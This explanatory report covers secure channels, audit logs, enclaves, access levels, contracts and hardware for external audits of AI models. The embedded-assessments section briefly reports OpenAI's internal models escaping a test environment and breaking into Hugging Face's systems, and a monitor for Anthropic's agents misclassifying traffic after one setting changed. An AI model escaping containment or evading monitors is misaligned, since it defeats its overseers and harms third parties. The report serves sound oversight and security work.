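# Secure audit logs and verified channels between AI model providers and external auditors

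## What providers and auditors need to prove to each other

In an external audit, people from outside the company that built an AI model test what it can do and how safely it behaves. The company (the provider) usually keeps the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, on machines it controls. The auditor may be a government institute, a non-profit or a contracted firm, and it often has secrets of its own, especially its test questions. Secure channels and audit logs let the two work together without revealing their secrets to each other. A secure channel carries data so that nobody in between can read it or change it unnoticed. An audit log records what happened during the test, so that either side, or a regulator years later, can check it.

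Google announced one such audit in August 2026. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, supplied questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) reports that the questions came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed and covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and biological weapons. The model and the questions were placed inside a secure enclave on a machine in Google's cloud. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates and encrypts in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The hardware can also sign a report that shows a remote party which software the enclave loaded, a process called remote attestation.

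In earlier audits, either the auditor had to hand over its questions or the provider had to hand over its weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes this choice from Google's side. In its own pilot, Google was both the provider and the cloud operator. The dangers are easier to see if a separate company runs the machines.

### What each side could lose or fake

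The provider's largest risk is losing control of the model's weights. RAND (2024), a research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. Weights can also leak after a provider shares them with vetted outsiders. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classifies this case as accidental exposure.

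Know-how can also leak, and it is harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a useful training technique may be simple enough to pick up from a short conversation or a visible screen. Charnock and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, raise the risk that an auditor who works for several providers could unintentionally carry such knowledge from one to another.

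An auditor needs to protect its test questions because, once a provider has seen them, they may end up in a later model's training data. A good score would then reflect memory as much as ability. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of 31 models. Some questions, such as those that test knowledge of weapons, are also dangerous in themselves.

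Any of the parties could also falsify an evaluation. A provider could give the auditor a cautious version of the model and sell customers a less cautious one. The cloud operator could run a different program and return its output as the model's answers. The auditor could report scores that the model did not achieve. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare the provider's temptation to cheat with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars carried software that recognised the official test from signs such as steering-wheel position and speed. An AI provider would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and still controls the system under test.

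| Actor | Starting position | What it could do | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Controls the model; in an ordinary online test, receives every question | Swap the model; train a later model on the test | Auditor and anyone who relies on the result |
| Auditor | Has approved access, sometimes to the model's internals | Leak weights or trade secrets; misreport scores | Provider |
| Cloud operator | Controls the machines and can touch the hardware | Read weights and questions from memory; run a different program | Both sides |
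| Outsider | Has no approved access; may sit on the network between the parties | Read or alter traffic; pose as one of the parties | Both sides |
| Insider at any of these organisations | Has a real login and knows the systems | Edit, delete or reorder log entries; copy secrets out | Whoever relies on the log |

Hurel and colleagues, supported by Google, drew up a similar list with 39 experts. Its seven categories are model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing its safety controls, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after its authorised period. The list is useful for the provider's concerns, but it omits the leak of an auditor's questions to the provider.

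### A minimum against whom?

Two attackers in the same row of the table can differ enormously in means. RAND therefore sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), on a scale from OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse the definitions:

| Level | People | Time and maximum budget | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
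| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals; also insiders, who have less money and skill but real access | Several months, $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources | One year, $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
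| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years, $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) apply this scale to audits in which the auditor works remotely and examines more of the model than its outputs. They assign each threat to a capacity level and add a score for intentionality. The intentionality score matters because a careless auditor and a bribed one can cause the same leak but require different remedies. Better procedures address carelessness, while protecting against bribery requires a system that does not depend on the auditor's goodwill.

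The levels also show why a requirement for "minimum" security should name the attacker. Encrypted connections and strong passwords may well keep out an OC1 hobbyist, but they don't stop an administrator who already has the password to the log, or an OC4 agency that can bribe staff or get into the building. Of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND examined, eight are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible at OC4 or OC5. A system that must stop OC5 therefore needs defences against those eight, which a system built to stop OC3 can reasonably leave out.

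These figures are rounded expert judgements, and the experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state levels. RAND also studied only theft and excluded attacks that alter a model, so the scale is of little use for assessing a provider that swaps its own model, which requires no hacking. A usable requirement has to specify the asset, the attacker's position and the attacker's capacity, such as "keep the test questions secret from the cloud operator's staff, up to OC3". The capacity level can differ by asset within one audit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a company that defends its weights against OC4 but its algorithmic know-how only against OC2.

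### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict between the two sides in set notation, where *m* is the model's owner (the provider) and *e* is the evaluator (the auditor). Each side knows a set of things, Iₘ or Iₑ, and the two sets may overlap. Each wants to keep part of its own set, Pₘ or Pₑ, from the other. For the audit, the provider requires a set of things Rₘ from the auditor, and the auditor requires a set Rₑ from the provider.

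A privacy problem exists if one side requires something that the other wants to keep private, for example if

Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅.

The problem is mutual if this holds in both directions:

Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅ and Pₑ ∩ Rₘ ≠ ∅.

An auditor may want to inspect the model's internal activity, which the provider guards. The provider, in turn, needs assurance that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits and not copying the model. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch everything the auditor does, but this also shows the provider the test questions, which it has no real need to read.

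"Information" in this definition includes assurances as well as facts and files, so neither side has to give up its private set if the required sets can shrink. An auditor who needs to know that the right model ran can accept proof of that in place of the weights, and the provider can accept proof that the test software sends no weights out. Most of the technical work on secure audits tries to produce such proofs. They do not resolve every conflict, because an auditor who wants to study the training data still has to see some of it.

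Contracts cover part of the gap. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules of engagement. A provider may also promise zero logging, meaning it will not store what the auditor sends. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that these arrangements have long kept test questions confidential. But in an ordinary online test the questions still reach the provider in readable form, and Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an auditor could verify that nobody kept them. The creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark acted on this doubt when they tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2024, using a "semi-private" set of questions and holding back the fully private set.

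A contract also helps only after someone has noticed the breach. If next year's model does better on the test, the auditor can't tell from the score alone whether the cause is a leak or progress. A leak could also be accidental, for example if an engineer forgot to delete a debugging copy and it ended up in training data. The auditor is often in a poor position to demand more than a contract. Access mostly depends on the provider's discretion (Brundage et al., 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*), and a provider that dislikes the terms of a voluntary audit can walk away.

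This much secrecy for auditors can have drawbacks. Outsiders cannot judge the quality of a test they never see, and a provider that knows the method may help to improve it. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could vouch for auditors, and that a provider can help by giving them more access and information instead of watching them work. The reply is reasonable, though they acknowledge that auditors will spend time rediscovering what the provider already knows.

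### The basic cryptographic tools

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. A model file of many gigabytes also yields 64 characters, and changing any bit of the file changes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an auditor who has the hash of the approved model can check a copy of the file against it. But the hash does not show who made it, and someone who can replace both the file and the published hash will go undetected.

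A commitment lets one party use a hash to fix a secret before revealing it. Before the audit, the auditor hashes its question file together with a long random number and publishes the result. Afterwards it can show the file and the number to a referee, who recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one. A match shows that the auditor did not rewrite the questions after the answers came in. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the secret were a whole-number score from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and look for the match.

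Public and private keys come in pairs. The owner gives the public key to everyone and keeps the private key secret. If an enclave creates such a pair, the auditor can encrypt its questions with the public key, and only the enclave can decrypt them. The cloud operator that carries the encrypted questions learns little beyond their approximate length.

To create a digital signature, the provider applies its private key to a statement such as "the model with this hash answered the test on 3 March", and anyone with the public key can verify the signature. If someone changes the date to 4 March, the check fails.

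All of this assumes that the auditor has the right public key. An impostor could send its own key under the provider's name, and its signatures would then verify. A certificate addresses this problem by providing a statement, signed by a party the auditor already trusts, that a certain key belongs to a certain person, company or device. For enclaves, the chip's manufacturer is the trusted party and signs a certificate for each genuine chip's key. Trask and colleagues warn that this arrangement fails if a chip's secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles its own certification keys.

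A report with a genuine signature can also be out of date. An attacker could record a machine's signed report on Monday, change the software on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. To detect this, the auditor first sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and requires the machine to include it in the report it signs. Monday's report would contain the wrong number, so the auditor would reject it.

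### Four separate goals

These tools serve different ends, and a system can achieve one goal while missing another.

Confidentiality means only the intended parties can read the data. Integrity means nobody can change the data without detection. Authenticity means the data really come from their named source. An encrypted connection to an impostor's server keeps eavesdroppers out and delivers every question intact, but to the wrong party. A signed log that anyone may read has integrity and authenticity but no confidentiality.

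The fourth goal is evidence that can convince a third party later, which requires more than authenticity between the two sides. Suppose the provider and the auditor share a secret key, and the provider attaches to each answer a code computed from the answer and the key. The auditor knows the answer came from the provider, since nobody else has the key. But the auditor could have used the same key to make up both the answer and the code, so a regulator can't tell which of them did. A digital signature removes that doubt, as long as the provider's private key has stayed secret.

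A signature shows who made a statement, but not whether it is true, so a provider can sign a record that names the wrong model. If log entries are only signed individually, whoever keeps the log can also delete one, and the remaining signatures will still verify. Detecting the deletion requires linking the entries together, for example in a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top value depends on every entry beneath it.

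## Choosing where the evaluation runs and agreeing the terms

Signatures and linked logs protect a record only after it has been created. Whoever controls the machine before then can swap the model or leave out an entry, so the parties first have to agree whose machine will run the test. The table compares the four main options, assuming no extra technical checks in the first three.

| Where the test runs | Who could change the model | Who could read or change the messages | Who could change the log | Tests it allows |
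|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's ordinary interface | Provider | Provider, whose servers receive every question | Provider for the server's log; auditor for its own transcript | Questions and answers, plus any internal signals the provider chooses to return |
| Provider's premises | Provider | Provider, if the auditor uses its devices and network | Provider | Anything up to full access to the model's internals; also interviews and tests of live internal systems |
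| Auditor's machines | Auditor after delivery, though the provider chooses which copy to send | Auditor | Auditor | Anything the delivered files and the auditor's hardware permit, but not the provider's live systems |
| Jointly controlled enclave | Neither side alone, if the hardware is sound and both have checked the software | Neither side alone, on the same conditions | Neither side alone while the log is inside; afterwards, whoever stores it | Only tests that both sides have approved |

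An API is an interface that lets an outside program send questions to a model and collect its answers. Most outside tests of frontier models have used one. When METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it API access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. But an ordinary API answer doesn't include proof of which model wrote it. API access also tends to come late, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* it has rarely begun more than a few weeks before a model's launch.

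An auditor can see far more on the provider's premises, though the provider still owns every machine. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can be the safer way to give deep access, because nobody has to send credentials over the internet and the provider can insist on locked rooms, escorts and company laptops. Other fields use similar controls. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems, and lawyers in US patent cases read the other side's source code on secured computers and may not take copies away. These controls mostly protect the provider. The auditor's best defence against a doctored system is to compare staff interviews, internal documents and its own tests, which works less well if employees censor themselves around visitors.

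If the provider sends the weights to the auditor, the auditor can run any test in private, but the provider has to trust the auditor's security with its most valuable file. The auditor also needs a lot of hardware. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, used eight Nvidia H200 processors to run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters.

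Pour Demain ran that experiment inside secure enclaves and found that tools for studying a model's internals worked there, although this was a feasibility test and not an audit of a provider's unreleased model. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave platform, call the arrangement a "verifiable clean room". The provider supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the questions and the test program, and both approve the software before either sends anything. In the design that Trask and colleagues used for Gemini, each participant checks the enclave for itself, so none has to rely on anyone else's verdict. *Auditor in a box*, a proposal in which a language model inside an enclave examines confidential material from both sides, adds a signed plan that neither side can change without the other's signature.

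Joint control depends on the software that both sides approved. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs a remote-login server with its firewall disabled. An administrator could log in and change the code after the auditor had received a genuine signed hash. The company hosting the enclave can also switch the machine off or delay messages. The choice of host matters because physical access to the hardware allows attacks that a remote party can't attempt.

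*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, therefore sets out three deployment topologies that distribute trust differently between the parties, so that as many providers as possible will take part. According to the paper, the underlying enclave technology is ready for production, but the layer that would let auditors examine a model's internals still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between the secure audit infrastructure that is possible and what companies have put in place.

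### How deep the access goes

The choice of host limits what an auditor can examine, but two audits on the same host can still allow very different levels of access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes three levels. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as log-probabilities (how likely the model rated each possible next word), and may let the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further on new data). White-box access lets the auditor view and change activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs, and use gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would affect its output.

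The paper then combines these depths with information and time to form three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the provider | Time | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions saved during training, versions without harmlessness training, and the option to switch off safety filters | System prompt, topics excluded from training, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
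| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, log-probabilities and the safety filters' responses | AL1 plus tool configurations and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Models with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to activations, gradients and safety filters, and fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

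The levels are useful shorthand, but a contract should also list the methods of access. The paper classes viewing activations as grey-box access but leaves it out of AL2, so an auditor promised "grey-box access" and one promised "AL2" could expect different things. More of one kind of access also doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of another. For example, even an auditor who has the full training data would find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) from outputs alone.

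Deeper access carries more risk for the provider. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and white-box access gives a dishonest auditor more ways to reconstruct the model. Hurel and colleagues, writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, pair a list of threats with an Access–Risk Matrix, a tool for identifying and reducing the security risks of third-party access. The matrix complements the access levels reasonably well, since the levels describe what the auditor receives and the matrix helps to decide which protections should come with it.

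The access an audit needs depends on how much confidence it is supposed to give. *Frontier AI Auditing* refers to "reasonable or high assurance" and says that high-stakes questions may need grey-box or white-box access, or "outside-the-box" access to resources beyond the model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for signs of scheming, warns that without deeper access outsiders may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo would benefit from such access, but the limits of black-box testing are well documented. Access has been modest in practice. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, and as of January 2026 no external evaluator appeared to have tried white-box methods on a closed model.

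### Embedded assessments

Some risks depend on how a company uses its models internally, so auditors can't find them by testing a copy of the model. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the provider with access like an employee's. METR carried out the first one at a frontier company in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify agent traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. METR said the flaw would be "highly non-obvious" to someone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

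Working on site does not guarantee good access, though. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had to delegate much of the analysis of roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The visit was planned for two days but lasted six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

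Anthropic and OpenAI then promised more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would have ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk teams. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September, promising employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

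The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, came out six days after Altman's promise. It lists five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company, keep editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them air their disagreements.
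3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. The company can redact only for a limited time and for narrow reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.
4. Companies do not retaliate against unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

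OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the post and the assessors' statements at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will search for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning (training by trial and reward) run yet. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

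Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published its terms in unusual detail. That makes it possible to compare them with the seven design questions that Charnock and colleagues pose for embedded assessments:

| Design question | Charnock and colleagues recommend | Transluce agreed |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment | Selected internal alignment evaluations |
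| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents, on a par with internal risk or alignment staff | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, transcripts of earlier runs, and safety documentation |
| How long does it last? | Continuously | Six weeks |
| When does it happen? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents | Once, from early December 2026, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
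| What terms govern it? | Access by default, and a stated reason for any refusal | OpenAI decides on extra requests; Transluce reports publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |
| What becomes public? | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | A final report, without results on internal-only models |
| Where do serious concerns go? | A senior safety employee, then the board or another oversight body | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee |

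OpenAI can withhold a good deal under these agreements. Transluce's terms let the company request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", a much broader category than the letter's signatories wanted. OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees may take part. Under Apollo's terms, redactions may cover the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI cannot ask for one simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish anything it learned from talking to employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides a formal attestation. (This attestation is a statement by the company and has nothing to do with the hardware's signed report on an enclave.)

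The agreements do limit what OpenAI can hide. Transluce receives no payment, the board committee gets its unredacted findings, and it can tell the public if redactions have meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, treats the right to explain the work's conditions and limitations as essential. This right doesn't restore missing evidence, but it lets evaluators tell readers that some is missing.

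Critics object that this is not what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers say the programme falls far short. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but he thinks the announcement appears to retreat from the September pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

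OpenAI presents the programme as a first phase and, as Mowshowitz reports, as fulfilling a separate set of commitments called the White House Accord. In its post, OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen according to what each evaluation needs. Starting this way is sound for security, since embedded evaluators may pick up know-how unrelated to their task. That risk is a good reason to limit access and the copying of material, but a much weaker reason to keep results on internal-only models out of public reports, because outsiders have no other way to examine those models.

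The episode also shows that evaluators have little bargaining power. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed the September letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted terms that fell short of those in the letter.

### What the law requires

A legal right to access would strengthen auditors' position, but so far the law provides one only loosely. The main European text is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers can sign to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. An appendix commits signatories to ensuring that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" conduct model evaluations. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also calls for "appropriate" access without defining how deep it should go, and says that "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or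 something more innovative.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* matches these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3. On this reading, a signatory must give its evaluators at least AL1 access, including the chain of thought and versions of the model with few safety measures. The reading is carefully argued from what the Code requires for monitoring after release and from what companies already do, but it is still an interpretation, and a provider could dispute it.

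The Commission has firmer powers under Article 92 of the AI Act, which it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A non-profit or contracted auditor cannot invoke these powers unless the Commission has appointed it.

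Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois's SB 315 as an example of a US regulatory requirement for third-party evaluation. It directs large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also retain a third party every year to independently audit their compliance with these requirements. Neither provision specifies how much access to the model third parties must have, so a developer could conceivably satisfy both without giving them access to the weights.

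### What the agreement should contain

Most of the detail therefore falls to the contract between provider and auditor, which should be in place before either side hands anything over.

The agreement should say who has custody of the weights, the test questions, the model's answers, the auditor's notes, the log and any encryption keys. It should also say where each item is stored, who has access to it and when it will be deleted. If the provider hosts the test, the auditor should keep its own copy of the log or leave one with a neutral third party, because otherwise the provider would hold the only record of its own examination. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach, and audit records could face the same demand. Charnock and colleagues recommend that an evaluator who receives such an order notify the provider, where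 the law allows, and seek confidential treatment for sensitive material.

The auditor needs notice of changes because a result applies only to the system tested. The agreement should identify the model version, system prompt, safety filters and tools, and require the provider to tell the auditor about any change to them during the test. It can also list later events that reopen the assessment, such as a major increase in capability, new tool access, a change in monitoring or a serious incident. Many of these events are visible only inside the provider, so the auditor has to rely on the provider to report them. A notice clause is much stronger if the auditor can also check the model's identity by technical means.

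Publication terms vary widely, even for the same evaluator. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, also published in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta shared non-public information but had no right to approve the text. The second arrangement is better for readers. Under a workable clause, the provider has a fixed number of days to correct errors and request redactions on listed grounds. The auditor then decides the final wording and states whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Some providers may want a clause that lets them block publication. An auditor that has to accept one should at least keep the right to disclose that the assessment took place, along with its purpose and dates.

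Finally, the parties need a procedure for disputes over access, redactions or whether a test stayed within its scope. Transluce's route to a board committee is a reasonable model for a voluntary audit, and Charnock and colleagues would add a government body for exceptional cases. The provider should promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope, and the contract should preserve whistleblowing rights. The contract should also require both sides to keep the log and the tested model version until any dispute is over, since deleting either could make the dispute impossible to settle.

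## Minimum hardware and what it costs in speed

The agreement should also describe the machine that will run the test. No official body appears to have published a minimum hardware specification for secure AI evaluations as of December 2026, so the parties have to write their own. Some existing documents come close. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, gives cloud companies and their customers general advice on secure enclaves. AEF-1, a 2025 document cited in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, but it was written by researchers and evaluators with no official mandate. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, publishes hardware requirements for companies that deploy proprietary models on them.

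A list of minimum hardware can start from what an attacker could do. The cloud operator could read the computer's main memory, so the processor must encrypt it. Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the GPUs and their links to the processor and to one another need protection too. An operator could also pretend to have secure hardware, so each chip needs a key that its manufacturer has certified. Someone also has to hold the keys that unlock the weights and the questions, and someone has to guard the building. The machine also needs enough GPU memory to hold the model.

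### Keeping the host out of memory

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, which are software-defined computers with their own operating systems. A program called the hypervisor divides the hardware among them and can normally read all their memory, but it can't read the memory of a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

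Trask and colleagues describe how the memory protection works. The chip creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in main memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software, including the cloud operator's, can read. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory.

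The host could also try to alter memory that it can't read. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) accepts AMD's older SEV feature as the minimum for AMD processors but recommends SEV-SNP because it protects against attacks on memory integrity. An audit should require SEV-SNP, since a host that could change memory could interfere with the model or its scores.

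Memory encryption doesn't stop an administrator who can log in. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing cloud software, can run a command that opens a session inside a confidential virtual machine and then access whatever the machine's own software can access. Their system therefore withholds decryption keys until it has checked the application itself, and disables tools that copy out the machine's memory.

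### Extending the protection to the GPU

A confidential GPU holds the weights unencrypted in its own memory and uses hardware access controls to keep the host out, which barely slows computation. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA B300 ran at 99.8% of its ordinary speed.

The connection between the processor and the GPU is harder to protect. Normally the GPU reads directly from the computer's main memory, but it can't read a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory. The data instead take a detour through a "bounce buffer":

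1. The processor encrypts the data and copies them to a shared area that the host can access.
2. The GPU fetches the encrypted data over the PCIe link, the standard connection between a processor and its devices.
3. The GPU decrypts the data inside its protected memory.

The model's answers return by the same route in reverse. The host can see that data are moving, but not what they contain.

A newer method, which combines the TDISP and IDE standards, would remove the detour by letting the GPU join the enclave directly and encrypting the link in hardware. Both the processor and the GPU must support it, and any switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. Schambach and colleagues report that NVIDIA had yet to support Intel's and AMD's versions for its confidential GPUs.

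### Protecting traffic between GPUs and servers

A model too large for one GPU has to exchange partial results between several GPUs for every token (word or piece of a word) it produces. In NVIDIA's servers these exchanges travel over fast links called NVLink, often through switches called NVSwitch. Protection of this traffic depends on the chip generation:

| Generation | Between GPUs | Between servers |
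|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Unencrypted links; "Protected PCIe" mode gives one customer the whole group of GPUs and switches | Needs separate encryption |
| Blackwell (HGX B200, B300) | Encrypted links across up to eight GPUs | Needs separate encryption |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | One protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Covers the rack's internal connections; traffic to other racks needs separate encryption |

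Hopper protects traffic between GPUs by keeping other customers off the links. NVIDIA (2025) describes the supported arrangement as eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, all assigned together. Someone who tapped a link inside the server could still read the traffic. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, confirm that Blackwell encrypts these links.

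Blackwell has a different weakness. A program on the host, called Fabric Manager, sets up the switches and controls which GPUs can communicate. Yin and Wang found that a customer can verify the GPUs and see whether the links are healthy, but cannot verify Fabric Manager or the routes it has set. Encryption should keep misdirected traffic unreadable, but the auditor still has to rely on the operator for part of the set-up, and the agreement should state this.

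Reserving the entire server for the audit is simplest. Yin and Wang ran workloads for two isolated customers at once on separate groups of B300s, but NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers one way of packaging software in containers, requires all the GPUs on a host to go to one confidential virtual machine. It lists B200s for multi-GPU use but the RTX Pro 6000, another Blackwell product, only for single-GPU use, so a contract needs to specify more than the chip generation.

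Protection across several servers is less mature. NVIDIA offers the Rubin rack as a single security domain, which should suit models that need more than eight GPUs. The Gemini pilot by Trask and colleagues needed only one H100 with 80 GB of memory, and they name encrypted clusters of many servers as their next milestone. Connections between GPUs have to be fast as well as private. With NVLink disabled, Yin and Wang's GPUs fell back to a network path of about 10 megabytes per second, compared with 510 gigabytes per second over NVLink.

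### Roots of trust, keys and locked doors

All these protections assume that the chips are genuine. A root of trust is the component where verification starts, and for confidential computing it sits inside the processor and the GPU. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a private signing key that the company fuses into each GPU at manufacture and never exposes to software. The GPU also will not start if NVIDIA has not signed its firmware (built-in control software).

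Many servers also have a separate root-of-trust chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which helps establish that the machine started in a known state. The Swiss cybersecurity centre NCSC notes that this assurance lasts only until unknown software loads and runs. A TPM also does not encrypt memory, so it cannot replace a confidential processor.

The weights and test questions should arrive encrypted, with their keys kept outside the server in a hardware security module (HSM), a device that stores keys and uses them internally so that ordinary software never handles them. Fortanix (2025), a security company, offers a system in which an HSM releases keys after a combined check of the processor and GPU. NVIDIA describes a similar sequence in which the model stays encrypted until the enclave passes remote attestation. The provider should control the key to the weights, and the auditor should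 control the key to the questions. If the cloud operator administered both keys, one dishonest employee might be able to approve the release of both.

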